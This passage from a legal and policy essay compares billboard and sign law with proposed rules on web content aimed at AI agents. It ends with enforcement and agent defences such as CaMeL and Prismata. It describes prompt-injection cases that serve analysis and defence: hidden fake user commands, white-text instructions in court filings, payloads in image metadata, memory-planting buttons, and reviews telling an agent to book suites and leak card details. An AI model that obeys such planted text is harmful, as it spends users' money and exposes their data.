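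In *Reed*, the Court also said that a law can be content-based if it defines speech by its "function or purpose". This put many billboard laws at risk, because advertising something located elsewhere can be described as a function, and an official has to read the sign to recognise it.

### City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising

In 2017, Reagan National Advertising asked Austin for permits to convert some of its off-premises billboards to digital displays, which can show several messages in quick succession. The city refused under the rule described above, though it allowed businesses to have digital signs on their own premises. Reagan sued, and another billboard company, Lamar, joined the case. The trial court ruled for the city, but the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, reversed in 2020. It held that a rule is content-based if an official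 has to ask who is speaking and what they are saying, and struck down the off-premises rule under strict scrutiny.

In April 2022, six of the nine Supreme Court justices voted to reverse, and Justice Sotomayor wrote an opinion for five of them. She called the appeals court's reading of *Reed* "too extreme". Austin's officials read a billboard only to learn whether it advertises something on the same site, and they treat all topics and opinions alike. She compared the rule with limits on asking for money. Minnesota's state fair, for example, could confine fundraising to fixed booths, even though an official has to listen to a conversation to know whether it is a request for money. She concluded that the off-premises distinction was content-neutral on its face.

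Justice Thomas, writing for three dissenters, imagined a sign outside a Catholic bookshop. "Buy More Books" would be lawful, but "Visit the Holy Land" would probably be an off-premises sign. The status of "Go to Confession" would depend on whether a priest ever hears confessions in the shop. Since only the words differ, Thomas argued, the law depends on content. He also saw no principled way to decide when a category is broad enough to escape strict scrutiny. Advertising for other places is narrower than advertising in general but broader than advertising for religious events elsewhere.

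Thomas has the stronger argument about language, since the bookshop's sign becomes unlawful because of what it says. Sotomayor answered that strict scrutiny exists to stop governments from suppressing ideas, and that a rule that treats every idea alike poses little danger of that. She added that the dissent's approach would make laws in tens of thousands of places presumptively unconstitutional. Thomas replied that cities could rewrite them, for instance by counting any sign within 500 feet of a building as on-premises. Officials could enforce such a rule by measuring distance, but it would also allow an ordinary billboard beside any building.

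Justice Alito agreed that the appeals court was wrong but thought the majority's statement too sweeping. Under Austin's definition, a coffee shop could advertise a new drink in its window but not urge customers to attend a city council meeting. He saw no problem with treating digital signs differently from painted ones. Even if a billboard's message were in a secret code, he wrote, anyone could tell whether the sign was digital. Limits on a sign's physical form are thus the easiest to defend, because applying them doesn't require understanding the message.

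The Supreme Court did not decide whether Austin's rule was constitutional. It sent the case back to the Fifth Circuit to apply intermediate scrutiny.

### How much proof of danger courts require

The Fifth Circuit upheld the code in March 2023. Under intermediate scrutiny, a rule is acceptable if it serves a significant government interest that the government would achieve less effectively without it. The companies conceded that safety and appearance were significant interests, so the dispute was about how well the rule served them. Southwick admitted that Austin had offered "little empirical evidence", but he thought common sense and the long history of sign regulation made up for the lack of it.

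The Seventh Circuit had been even more deferential earlier that year, when it upheld a similar rule in Madison, Wisconsin. In a passage that Southwick quotes, it called the connection between billboards and traffic safety "too obvious to require empirical proof".

Researchers have not found it so obvious, as the inconclusive Texas billboard study shows. Justice Breyer, who joined the majority in *City of Austin*, mentioned some data, including a study of about 450 crashes in Alabama and Florida that the federal government had cited in its brief. This is evidently the study by Sisiopiku and colleagues, whose results were fragile. Breyer cited it only to show that the city's concern was reasonable, and it may be enough for that, but not to show that Austin's rule prevents crashes.

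Judge Elrod dissented from the Fifth Circuit's decision, arguing that the majority claimed to apply intermediate scrutiny but used the much weaker test that courts apply to ordinary economic laws. The city bore the burden of proof, and it had offered no studies showing that converting a limited number of old billboards was more dangerous than letting shops put up digital signs with the same technology. She also argued that *Metromedia* had deferred to San Diego only on commercial speech, whereas Austin's rule also covered political and religious messages.

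Elrod relied on *City of Cincinnati v. Discovery Network* (1993), in which the Supreme Court rejected a ban on sidewalk racks for commercial handbills. The city allowed newspaper racks, which were just as ugly and much more numerous. Southwick replied that the Court has always seen a real difference between on-premises and off-premises signs. He also cited evidence, produced when the case was at the Supreme Court, that on-premises digital signs distract drivers less.

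Elrod's criticism is persuasive on the available evidence, but the courts' deference has a limit. Southwick cites a Supreme Court ruling that the amount of evidence a government needs varies with "the novelty and plausibility" of its justification. Austin needed little evidence because cities have regulated billboards for well over a century. A legislature that restricts a new kind of speech for a new reason cannot rely on that history.

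### Rulings from 2025 and 2026

Recent decisions show that a content-neutral rule can still fail, and that tradition can count against a restriction as well as for it. In April 2025 the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, Georgia and Alabama, struck down a ban on portable signs in Fort Myers Beach, Florida, after a street preacher challenged it. According to Courthouse News' *11th Circuit strikes down Florida town's portable sign ban*, the judges agreed that the ban was content-neutral but stressed the role of handheld signs in the country's history of free expression.

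In April 2026, the same court ruled on Atlanta's limits on off-premises signs near freeways. Pryor held that the limits were content-neutral under *City of Austin* and sent the case back to the trial court to apply intermediate scrutiny. Law360's *Media Co. To Seek High Court's Ear In Atlanta Signage Battle* reports that a trial judge has since paused the case because the sign company plans to ask the Supreme Court for review. Pryor expressly left open whether the ordinance is constitutional, although Law360 describes it as having passed constitutional muster.

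Salina's rules did worse. The Cozy Inn, a hamburger restaurant in the city, hired an artist in 2023 to paint its wall with aliens in burger-shaped flying saucers firing ketchup and mustard. The city regulated signs but not murals. Officials stopped the work. They considered the painting a sign because the flying saucers looked like the restaurant's burgers, and it was about eight times the size permitted for signs. They had not objected to a baseball training centre's large painting of a baseball game. The restaurant applied for a permit, and after almost three months the city put the application on indefinite hold.

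The trial judge found that the distinction failed even intermediate scrutiny. In a passage quoted in Salina311's *Federal Judge Rules City of Salina Violated First Amendment*, he pointed out that the city would have allowed the same burger picture on, say, a pizza restaurant across the street. The city had not shown why the picture would be any less distracting or ugly there. On appeal, according to Salina311's *Cozy Inn case update* (2026), Salina argued that its written definition covers any outdoor display that announces, advertises or draws attention to something, whatever the topic.

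The Tenth Circuit ruled for the restaurant on October 30, 2026. It upheld the trial judge's decision on the sign code and his finding that the city's handling of the permit was a prior restraint, meaning officials had blocked speech in advance. Ten days later, Salina's mayor told staff to draft amendments that comply with the rulings, as Hays Post's *Salina burger joint sign battle ends as city concedes to court ruling* (2026) reports.

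Austin and Salina both had to compare a sign with the building it stood on, but Austin favoured signs about the business on the site, while Salina restricted pictures only if they related to that business. Austin could justify its rule by a long tradition and a shop's need to identify itself. Salina had no comparable reason to think that a picture of a burger on a burger restaurant was more dangerous than an unrelated picture. Judges who defer to a city's belief that signs distract drivers may still ask why it restricts one sign but not another that is just as distracting.

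### England's case-by-case safety test

English law addresses danger more directly. Under regulations from 2007, a local planning authority deciding whether to permit an advertisement must act in the interests of "amenity", meaning the look and character of the area, and public safety. Safety includes the risk to road users and the chance that the advertisement will obscure a traffic sign or make it harder to interpret. The authority judges each sign at its location, so it can refuse a screen beside a complicated junction and allow the same screen on a quiet street. It can also order the removal of an existing advertisement that endangers the public.

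An English authority therefore doesn't have to defend a general category such as off-premises signs, and an advertiser can't defeat the rule by finding a similar sign that the rule doesn't cover. But officials have more discretion, and applicants find it harder to predict the result. In the United States, such an open-ended permit test would invite the objection that officials could use it to block messages they dislike. The English regulations address that risk by barring an authority from restricting the subject, content or design of an advertisement unless amenity or safety requires it. A refused applicant can appeal to the national government, whose planning inspector reconsiders the sign's effect on the site.

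## Would limits on content aimed at agents violate free speech

Sign law offers models for at least four limits on what people may place in front of AI agents. In the table, "operator" means the deployer or agent maker whose standing instructions an agent follows.

| Draft rule | Wording | Model in sign law |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonation rule | Nobody may place an instruction that poses as coming from an agent's user or operator | Bans on imitation traffic signs |
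| Concealment rule | Nobody may hide agent-directed content from human visitors | Limits on a sign's physical form |
| Labelling rule | Paid content aimed at agents must carry a label that agents receive | Permit tags that many states require on billboards |
| Checkout rule | No host may show third-party promotion on pages where visitors pay, log in or give consent | Zoning of off-premises signs |

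All four limits restrict what people write, but the First Amendment may still not apply to them. US courts treat some uses of words as outside its coverage, and legislatures can regulate those uses for any ordinary reason. An order that only a machine will read might be one such use.

### Trading signals and computer code

In the 1990s, the company AVCO sold Recurrence, a program that tracked currency-futures prices and signaled when to trade, for as much as $4,500. AVCO's advertising told buyers to "follow the signals with no second-guessing" and claimed that the system had turned $10,000 into $544,704, without disclosing that the trades were hypothetical. People who followed the signals lost money. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) sued for fraud and for failing to register as a trading adviser.

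AVCO's owner argued that the signals were speech, so the government could not make him register before publishing them. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, disagreed in *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Anthony Vartuli* (2000). AVCO meant its customers to act on each signal mechanically, "without the intercession of the mind or the will of the recipient". The court saw none of the reasons for protecting speech, such as the pursuit of truth or personal autonomy, as applying to such signals, even though a person rather than a wire carried the order to the market.

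The Second Circuit limited this ruling. It said that customers who used the program as a source of advice may well have received protected speech, and it told the trial judge to narrow an injunction that would have covered them. It also warned that doctors, restaurant customers and religious leaders all give commands, so each case needs "careful and particularized analysis". One of the three judges did not join the constitutional reasoning. A year earlier, in *Taucher v. Born* (1999), a federal trial court in Washington had ruled for publishers of newsletters, trading manuals and software who objected to the same registration requirement.

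Computer code raises a similar problem, and the Third Circuit's *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026) reviews the main cases. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a professor wanted to publish an encryption program without a government licence. The Ninth Circuit held that source code, the version programmers read, was expressive as cryptographers used it, because they used it to state ideas and check each other's work. It did not rule on object code, the version machines run. The court later withdrew the opinion for a rehearing that never took place, so *Bernstein* is influential but not binding.

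*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) concerned a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. The Second Circuit said that a programmer's communication with a computer is never protected, while communication with the program's user sometimes is. It treated communication with other programmers as speech. The court still upheld a ban on distributing the program, because the ban applied only to what the code could make a computer do.

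The Third Circuit went further in February 2026, in a case about files for 3D-printing guns. It held that the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code, and that anyone who claims protection must show an expressive use. The court remarked that kicking someone in the shins also communicates an idea, but nobody has a constitutional right to do it. In its petition to the Supreme Court, the losing side argues that the ruling put the appeals courts in open conflict (Defense Distributed, 2026). According to *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case* (Edwards, 2026), the justices told New Jersey in September to respond.

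### An agent that can refuse

Under these precedents, a hidden line ordering the traveller's agent to book a suite looks like an unprotected command. Whoever planted it wants what AVCO advertised, action without second thoughts, and here no person has to act between the instruction and the purchase. Some planted text is very close to code. Khodayari and colleagues classed 157 of the instructions they found as command injection, including one to delete a database's table of users.

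But agents do not automatically obey the text they read. Most of the models that Ye and colleagues tested nearly always ignored a bare fake command. When a sentence does influence an agent, it works through its meaning, much as it would with a human assistant. In 2001, the judges in *Corley* noted that computers would increasingly be able to execute instructions written for people. If the First Amendment did not protect instructions that a computer can carry out, it would no longer protect a good deal of ordinary English.

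Both arguments focus too much on the machine. If protection depended on whether the agent deliberates, the same line would be speech when a model refuses it and a mere trigger when a model obeys it, and a software update could change its legal status. It makes more sense to look at the people sending and receiving the message. A hotel that tells agents its rooms are quiet is informing travellers, just as it would be if a traveller's secretary opened its letter, but a line telling the agent to ignore the traveller's price limit informs no one. The case for First Amendment coverage is therefore strong for the description and weak for the order, though a court could reasonably disagree. A careful legislature would draft its rules to survive even if the First Amendment covers both.

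### Whose interest as a listener counts

Much of the recent scholarship on AI and free speech is about what AI systems say, rather than what people say to them. Whether AI output counts as speech is still an open question. The first court to face it was "not prepared" to call a chatbot's output speech, and the case then settled (Lyons, 2026, *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*). But some of the arguments also apply to content aimed at agents. *The Listener's First Amendment*, a law review article on chatbots, treats the First Amendment as partly a protection for audiences and stresses that the audience is human. By the same logic, the listener in the hotel example is the traveller, since the agent has no interest of its own in hearing the hotel's pitch or in being spared it.

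The traveller has an interest in learning about hotels, even from text that only machines will read, but no interest in having strangers secretly give her agent orders. Whether she wants advertising is up to her. *Pluralism and Listeners' Choices Online* comments on a theory that free speech law should match willing speakers with willing listeners, and that "listeners' choices matter more than speakers'". Under that theory, a law that enforces a user's own instruction to keep advertisements away from her agent is easier to defend than a law that makes the choice for every user. The Supreme Court took a similar view of junk mail in *Rowan v. Post Office Department* (1970), when it upheld a law that let householders stop mailings they considered sexually provocative.

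Peter Salib, a law professor, argues that the First Amendment is less strict about rules on tools for speaking or listening, such as loudspeakers, than about rules on speech itself. An agent that reads for its user is a listening tool. If he is right, a legislature has more freedom to tell agent makers how to handle web pages than to tell people what to write on them.

### Four hard cases

Read literally, the draft rules would prohibit some things that few people would want to ban. Consider four examples:

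- A publisher puts "Do not train on this content" in an HTTP header.
- A blogger writes in white text that the agent's user wants a story about a unicorn.
- A researcher publishes a page with a hidden fake user command to see which agents obey.
- A hotel pays a booking site to show a visible, truthful paragraph written for agents.

| | Impersonation rule | Concealment rule | Labelling rule | Checkout rule |
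|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training notice | Allowed | Banned | No label needed | Allowed |
| Joke | Banned | Banned | No label needed | Allowed |
| Test page | Banned | Banned | No label needed | Allowed |
| Sales pitch | Allowed | Allowed | Label needed | Banned at the checkout |

### Posing as the user

The impersonation rule has the firmest legal footing because much of what it prohibits is fraud. For example, a hotel that falsely tells an agent that its user has approved a booking is lying to get money. In *Vartuli*, the false advertising was the easy issue to decide. Governments may punish fraud, and misleading commercial speech has no First Amendment protection.

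Lies have some free speech protection. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against falsely claiming to have received military medals, but the leading opinion accepted laws against impersonating government officials. Similar reasoning applies to content that pretends to come from an agent's user. Its author misuses the user's authority and loses little by having to speak in his own name.

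A Connecticut court punished this kind of deception in August 2026. Matthew Elliott, who was representing himself in a lawsuit, filed motions with white text telling any AI that reviewed them to agree with him. The judge found the text after noticing odd white space on a paper copy. Berman (2026), in *Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection*, quotes the judge's explanation that such text works by making a system treat it "as though it had come from the system's operator". The court does not use AI to review filings, so the text had no effect, but the judge still sanctioned Elliott by making him file on paper. Bush and Gray (2026), in *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks*, say this appears to be the first US decision to punish an injection aimed at a court.

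The decision gives only limited support to a general law. The judge relied on the duty of candour that everyone owes a court and on the court's power over its own proceedings. A legislature has no comparable power over web pages.

A rule on content aimed at agents should consider intent, unlike traffic codes, which prohibit imitation signs regardless of intent. Models identify the source of text partly by its style, so an innocent paragraph that sounds like a user's request may be mistaken for one. The writer cannot see this happen, and it may happen with one model but not another. The rule should cover only false claims of authority made knowingly to get an agent to hand over money or data, or otherwise act against the user's interests.

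That wording would also handle jokes and test pages. Elliott said he had been auditing the court's AI and that his later hidden messages were a joke, but he had kept hiding text after a warning, and the judge did not believe him. Other people deserve more benefit of the doubt. Khodayari and colleagues found 1,463 copies of an instruction to tell a story, all on two sites, and generating a story costs the user almost nothing. Courts also strongly protect humour. FIRE, a free-speech advocacy group, points to *Kohls v. Bonta*, in which a federal court struck down a California law on election deepfakes and stressed that satire and parody keep their protection when people make them with new technology. The wording would also protect a researcher whose page only records which agents obeyed, but not one whose page makes strangers' agents spend money.

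A legislature might prefer a simpler ban on all instructions to AI systems, but that would be much more vulnerable to a free speech challenge. The ban would define speech by its function, so a court could find it content-based under *Reed*. The government could cite *City of Austin*, which discussed a state fair's restriction on requests for money, and argue that instructions can be regulated in the same way. But the fair only confined those requests to fixed booths, whereas the ban would prohibit instructions everywhere. It would also cover an activist's page urging AI systems to refuse military work, which expresses a political opinion. A court would probably apply strict scrutiny and strike the ban down.

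### Hidden text

Applying the concealment rule requires reading the text, even though the rule at first seems easier to defend than the impersonation rule because it concerns form. An inspector can often tell whether text is invisible without considering what it says, as with Justice Alito's digital billboards. But the rule covers only text directed at agents, and the inspector must read a text to decide whom it addresses.

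Such a limit would also catch a lot of harmless text, which is the larger problem. The training notice is honest and addresses machines, so its author has good reason to put it where machines look. One of the headers that Khodayari and colleagues found was called X-AI-License. They counted 2,051 instructions meant to protect copyright. Nearly all also told the model to drop its task, though their search phrases made that result more likely. Most of the agent-directed headers that Andrews found were harmless too. Bush and Gray add that documents can contain hidden layers for accessibility or text recognition, so hidden text alone does not prove an attack.

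A ban that burdens so much innocent text to reach a small amount of harmful text would probably fail intermediate scrutiny. Writers also do not ordinarily have to make a text readable to everyone, and they may publish in Latin or in cipher.

Concealment is more useful as evidence. The judge in Elliott's case treated the concealment as proof of malicious purpose, because Elliott could have addressed the court's AI in "plain, visible words". A court applying the impersonation rule could reason the same way.

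A narrower rule against hiding commercial text from people might also survive a free speech challenge. Such text is common enough to matter. Khodayari and colleagues found 1,040 instructions promoting content or products and 502 demanding positive reviews, and Search Engine Journal reports a May 2026 study that found hidden injections in roughly 1 percent of 196,682 CVs. If a hotel shows people one description and secretly gives their agents a rosier one, it misleads its customers, and the government may forbid that. A separate page for agents, like the one Time serves, is different if anyone who asks can read it. Requiring sites to make the agents' version available to people would protect users almost as well as a ban, without silencing anyone.

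### Labels on paid content

Laws that force people to speak also raise First Amendment problems, but courts are lenient about factual disclosures in advertising. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court allowed Ohio to require the missing information, holding that a state may compel a purely factual and uncontroversial disclosure if it is reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court added that the harm the disclosure addresses must be at least potentially real.

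A label reading "paid" should meet this test. Whether a hotel paid for its place on a booking site is a fact, and a traveller whose agent treats an advertisement as an impartial recommendation has been misled. Labels have little effect on agents' choices, as Allouah and colleagues found when they tested a "Sponsored" tag. This doesn't defeat the case for a label, because disclosure is meant to inform, and a user may want her agent to tell her which of its suggestions were paid for.

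However, the label must reach the agent. AVCO also had a disclaimer, but put it on a separate page and introduced it as something the CFTC required. The Second Circuit accepted the trial judge's finding that AVCO had not displayed it prominently. On the web, an agent's software can accidentally separate a label from its advertisement, as happened in the experiment by Guo and colleagues. A sensible rule would require the label to be part of the advertisement's text.

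A more ambitious label would be riskier because, as Coleman (2026) warns in slides for Kentucky legislators, courts often strike down compelled disclosures that are subjective or overly burdensome. For example, "This text may manipulate your assistant" is a judgement many advertisers would dispute. The rule should also exempt political messages, since the court in *Kohls* struck down the deepfake law's disclosure requirements along with its restrictions.

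The labelling rule would not cover the "Summarize with AI" buttons that Microsoft found, because the companies were promoting themselves on their own pages and did not pay another site to host the buttons. The impersonation rule fits better, since the buttons send the request to trust the company as if the user had written it.

### Promotion at the checkout

Courts judge restrictions on advertising by the test from *Central Hudson Gas & Electric v. Public Service Commission* (1980), in which the Supreme Court struck down New York's ban on promotional advertising by electric utilities. Advertising is protected only if it concerns something lawful and is not misleading. To restrict protected advertising, the government must have a substantial interest, and the restriction must directly advance that interest and be no more extensive than necessary.

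The hotel's truthful paragraph passes the first step, even if it works very well on agents. The government can't ban advertising for being persuasive. According to the Third Circuit, the Supreme Court struck down a law on pharmacy data in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) partly because the state meant to suppress marketing that conflicted with its goals.

The meaning of "misleading" is less clear when the reader is an agent. The Federal Trade Commission judges advertising aimed at a particular group from that group's point of view, so a regulator might argue that text which reliably misleads agents is deceptive even if no person would misread it. Such text should count as deceptive when the user ends up acting on a false belief about the product, but not merely because certain adjectives sway a model.

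Supporters of the checkout rule could also use an old argument about billboards. In *Packer Corporation v. Utah* (1932), the Supreme Court let Utah ban tobacco advertising on billboards and streetcar signs while allowing it in newspapers. Justice Brandeis adopted the state court's reasoning that people choose to open a newspaper and can turn off a radio, but cannot avoid a billboard. The case is more useful as an argument than as a precedent, because the Court did not decide it on First Amendment grounds and did not extend the First Amendment to advertising until the 1970s.

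Agents are more captive than drivers in one respect. A driver can keep her eyes on the road, but a model processes every word its software gives it, including words it should ignore. Agents are less captive in two other respects. The user chooses to send her agent to a site, much as a reader chooses to pick up a newspaper, and the agent's software can remove text before the model sees it, whereas drivers have no such filter for billboards. The captive-audience argument is strongest for pages the user can't reasonably leave, such as a government visa portal or, to a lesser degree, a checkout page after a long search.

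Even there, the evidence for the rule is poor. In the shopping experiments, the shop itself caused most of the harm to users at the checkout, through practices such as inflated totals and extras ticked in advance. The checkout rule would allow those practices and ban a third party's honest offer, which resembles Cincinnati's mistake with its handbill racks. A legislature also could not do what Austin did and cite a long tradition in place of data.

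A legislature could fix some of these problems by limiting the rule to commercial promotion that interrupts a payment, and by first running trials with agents, which are cheap. If the trials showed that third-party offers cause current models to make unwanted purchases, the rule would have a chance of surviving under *Central Hudson*. For now, a ban on pre-ticked extras would prevent more harm and restrict less speech.

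### Proportionality in Europe

European courts would approach these questions differently. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the freedom to receive and impart information, but allows restrictions that have a clear legal basis, serve a legitimate aim and are necessary in a democratic society. Judges weigh a restriction against its purpose without first having to classify it as content-based or content-neutral, and they give governments considerable latitude over commercial speech. The European Union's Digital Services Act already requires online platforms to make advertisements recognisable to the people who use them, so requiring a label for agents would extend an existing duty. The Act also forbids platform designs that deceive or manipulate these users.

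Whether the speaker has other outlets matters a lot in this balancing. In *Mouvement raëlien suisse v. Switzerland* (2012), the European Court of Human Rights upheld, by nine votes to eight, a Swiss city's refusal to allow a religious group's posters in public spaces, partly because the group could still use its website and hand out leaflets. By that reasoning, a ban on hidden commercial text would be a mild restriction, since the advertiser could print the same words where people can see them.

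## How placement rules could be enforced, and what technical measures can do instead

A ban on hidden commercial text could survive constitutional challenges and still achieve nothing if nobody can find the text or the person who wrote it. A county inspector who suspects that a billboard is illegal can drive past it, measure it, look up the landowner and send a notice. On the web, an inspector would have to find the content, show that it is aimed at agents, identify who placed it, get it removed and punish whoever is responsible. All of this is harder than on a road, and some of it may be impossible when a competent criminal placed the content.

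### From finding a page to punishing its author

An inspector can check a billboard by looking at it, but checking a web page means reading the files behind it, including the image files. In *We Need a Same-Origin Policy for AI Agents*, the researcher jeybird248 describes how a job applicant hid 120 lines of instructions in the metadata of a headshot, and a hiring platform's agent carried them out. Some sites also send agents a separate page, so the inspector has to load each page at least twice, once as an ordinary browser and once as a popular agent, and compare the results. Many differences will be innocent, since prices and advertisements change from one visit to the next.

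A web page that addresses "AI assistants" by name is as clearly meant for agents as a billboard is for drivers, but a sentence claiming that guests love a hotel could be meant for anyone. The best evidence of the intended audience is often the method of delivery, such as a server that sends the sentence only to agents. Paired trials, with and without the sentence, can show that it changes what agents do, but not that its author intended this.

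A billboard stands on land with a registered owner, and many states require the billboard to carry a permit tag. Whoever places content on the web to capture agents' attention usually owns the site, but some domain owners keep their names out of the public registration records, and anyone can write a hotel review from a throwaway account.

New York's legislature has passed a bill, the Stealth Crawler Prohibition Act, that would let a news publisher subpoena an internet provider for the identity of whoever ran an undisclosed crawler, without first filing a lawsuit. Martinez, Eissa and Brandenburg (2026), in *Web Scraping Digest*, note that the bill doesn't appear to restrict what the publisher may then do with the name. The bill protects websites from agents, but a traveller whose agent has been robbed needs the same kind of information about whoever placed the content. Failing to restrict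 how the name is used would be more dangerous in a law on web content, because a company could allege manipulation in order to unmask an anonymous critic. A judge should at least see evidence of a loss or of a false claim of authority before ordering anyone to reveal a name.

Arizona's highway authority can take down a fake traffic sign itself, but an agency that wants a web page removed has to go through the host, which may be in a country that ignores the request. Whoever posted the page may also have similar pages elsewhere, as one of the fraudsters in Zscaler's report did. Removal may also come too late if an assistant has already saved the page's instruction to its memory, as the "Summarize with AI" buttons are designed to make it do.

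Fines work against companies like the ones behind those buttons but do little to deter an anonymous thief abroad. Against thieves, the realistic aim is to keep agents from reading the page, and private companies can do that much faster than courts.

### Who could act as inspector

Search engines already do much of the inspector's work, since they fetch pages in bulk and have fought hidden text for decades. Google's spam policies for web search forbid hiding text to manipulate the search engine, such as by putting white text on a white background. They also forbid cloaking, which means showing the search engine one page and people another. Google can rank offending pages lower or remove them from its results. Under Microsoft's guidelines for Bing, which mention prompt injection by name, sites that attempt it on Bing's language models may be demoted or delisted.

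Both companies wrote these rules to protect their own systems. Text that targets a traveller's agent but not Bing's models seems to fall outside Microsoft's wording. Extending the rule to other companies' agents would be simple and would help against frauds that depend on search traffic, like the fake software documentation Zscaler found. It would not help against a malicious email, or against a single poisoned review on a popular booking site, since no search engine would delist the site.

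Advertising networks can enforce placement rules more easily because they know who is paying and can inspect an advertisement before it runs. Google's advertising rules already allow it to suspend advertisers who show its reviewers a different page from the one users see. But the reviewer is now often an AI system, and the page for military-style glasses in Unit 42's data was written to fool one. A network that relies on AI to check advertisements has to protect that system as carefully as any other agent.

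A host that knows who its contributors are can enforce stricter rules. In 2025, the International Conference on Machine Learning declared that hiding a prompt in a submitted paper is scientific misconduct if the prompt is meant to win a favourable review from a language model. The organisers have every author's name and can reject the paper, so they don't need a subpoena or a foreign court. Because the rule depends on purpose, it doesn't cover a paper that merely quotes a prompt injection.

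Chrome, Firefox and Safari all use Google's Safe Browsing list to warn people about phishing and malware, and agent makers could keep a similar shared list of pages that attack agents. A blocklist works wherever the person who placed the content lives. Its main drawback is that a crude filter also catches harmless sites, as Andrews found with headers. Site owners would need a quick way to appeal, especially if the agent maker also sells travel and has a commercial reason to block a rival.

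Public agencies are slower than any of these companies, but they can demand records, run their own tests and check whether private inspectors treat sites fairly. However, the US Supreme Court held in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing speech the officials dislike. An agency that threatened a search engine until it delisted lawful pages would therefore have the same First Amendment problem as an agency that banned the pages itself.

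### Building agents that survive bad pages

Road engineers put up guard rails because some drivers will be distracted no matter how few signs there are. Agent designers can likewise assume that an agent will sometimes read hostile text, and can limit the consequences.

One approach is to settle the agent's plan before it reads anything written by a stranger. In a design called CaMeL, a model that sees only the user's request writes out all the steps. Text that arrives later can supply values, such as a price, but cannot add a step. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) reported that CaMeL completed 77 percent of test tasks with its guarantees in force, compared with 84 percent for an undefended system. Those tasks used tools with known functions. *Prismata* (Villa and Tan, 2026) argues that such designs struggle on the web because the right step depends on what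 the page contains. For example, the traveller's agent can't plan which button to press on a booking site it has never seen.

Another approach is to take powers away from the agent once it has read an untrusted page. An agent that can no longer send email cannot leak the mailbox that way, whatever instructions the page contains. But a booking agent has to read strangers' descriptions and then pay one of them, so a strict version of the rule would prevent the booking. A spending cap is less restrictive. If the cap is €300 for the two nights in Paris, a trick can cost the traveller at most €300.

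Villa and Tan designed Prismata to set such limits separately for each part of a page. It sits between the browser and the agent. For every button, link and form field, it extracts the chain of elements that leads to that item from the top of the page's code, then uses a language model to decide whether the user's task requires the item. The model receives no other part of the page, so a line planted in a guest review does not affect the decision about the "account settings" button.

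Prismata also sorts content by whether it comes from the site's developers, its users, sellers on the site, or outsiders such as advertisers. It works through the page's code from the top down, so when it reaches a heading such as "Reviews", it can classify everything under that heading as users' writing without reading it. The agent sees only the content its task requires, and can read that content but not click on it. Ordinary software enforces these limits and rejects any forbidden click, so the outcome no longer depends on the agent's judgement.

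The researchers tested three kinds of attack in WebArena, a set of mock websites, with these average results:

| | Without Prismata | With Prismata |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 85.5% | 0.7% |
| Tasks completed under attack | 4.5% | 23.0% |
| Tasks completed with no attack | 29.9% | 26.6% |

The last row shows that Prismata made the agent fail about one in nine of the tasks it would otherwise have completed. The agent would face this loss on every site, although planted instructions are rare on the public web. Prismata also needs extra calls to a language model, but it can reuse its decisions on similar pages. It seems worth using for an agent with a payment card and access to a mailbox, but not for one that only summarises articles. It is hard to know how these drawbacks would change with a stronger agent, since this one failed most of its tasks even when nobody attacked it.

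Prismata needs no cooperation from websites. Villa and Tan examined more than 90,000 pieces of untrusted content on over 1,500 popular sites and estimated that their two mechanisms would leave about 0.1 percent of cases unprotected. The system handles only text, depends on the site itself being honest, and is meant to stop only attacks that need more powers than the user's task. Suppose a guest review contains instructions for the traveller's agent to book an expensive suite and message the card details to a stranger. Prismata should disable messaging, because booking a room doesn't require it. It may also remove the review if the traveller never asked about reviews. But if the agent needs the reviews, it will read the part about the suite and still be able to book it. Villa and Tan treat fake reviews as a matter for the platform's moderators.

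Agent makers can also improve security without waiting for better models, by changing the software around the model. *Harness Matters* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied this software, which interprets the request, prepares the page and carries out the clicks. The study counted a failed attack as a successful defence only if the agent could complete the same interaction without the attack, so agents got no credit for incompetence. Attacks on the open-source systems succeeded 32.55 percent of the time overall, but that figure includes harmful requests from users, so it is not a rate for web content. The commercial agents did better but were still vulnerable. Both the model and the surrounding software significantly affected security. Filtering what the model sees and tying its plans to the user's original goal both helped against hostile pages.

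None of these measures does much about inflated totals or pre-selected extras, because the agent pays them while doing its job. Asking the user before payment can catch both. The request should state the payee, the total and the cancellation terms, and ordinary software should copy these from the checkout page, since a misled agent may write a misleading summary. Frequent requests can wear users down, however. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six "traps"* lists approval fatigue among the traps aimed at human supervisors, and it is unclear how many bad payments people would stop. Asking only about payments above a set amount would keep the requests rare enough for people to read them.

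### Open labels and dishonest placers

Franklin and colleagues also want web standards that flag content meant for AI systems, along with reputation systems and verifiable information about sources. The closest thing in wide use is llms.txt, a voluntary file that describes a site to language models. Honest sites can use it to address agents openly, but no authority checks what sites write in it. jeybird248 complains that no standard marks which parts of a page are safe for an agent to read. A "safe" label would be worthless if the people who place content could apply it themselves.

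Labels are more useful when the person applying them did not write the content. A booking site has no reason to lie about which paragraphs guests wrote, and because it controls the page, it can label them without a dishonest guest's cooperation. Prismata already relies on such labels. Villa and Tan estimate that on sites that follow existing good practice, the share of cases left unprotected falls from about 0.1 percent to 0.017 percent.

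This doesn't work when the host is the crook, as with the fake DeBank site. Reputation is a better defence there, because agents can distrust a new site that asks for money or claims to be a famous service. But relying on reputation is unfair to honest newcomers, since a family hotel that opened its website last month has no more of a record than a fraudster who did the same. When a site has a low reputation, an agent should therefore check a second source or ask its user rather than refuse the booking.

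Honest labels could also help indirectly. If nearly all legitimate businesses addressed agents in a visible paragraph or a known file, instructions hidden elsewhere would stand out, and inspectors could focus on them. At present, a missing label proves very little because most honest sites have none.

### Bills that would make agents identify themselves

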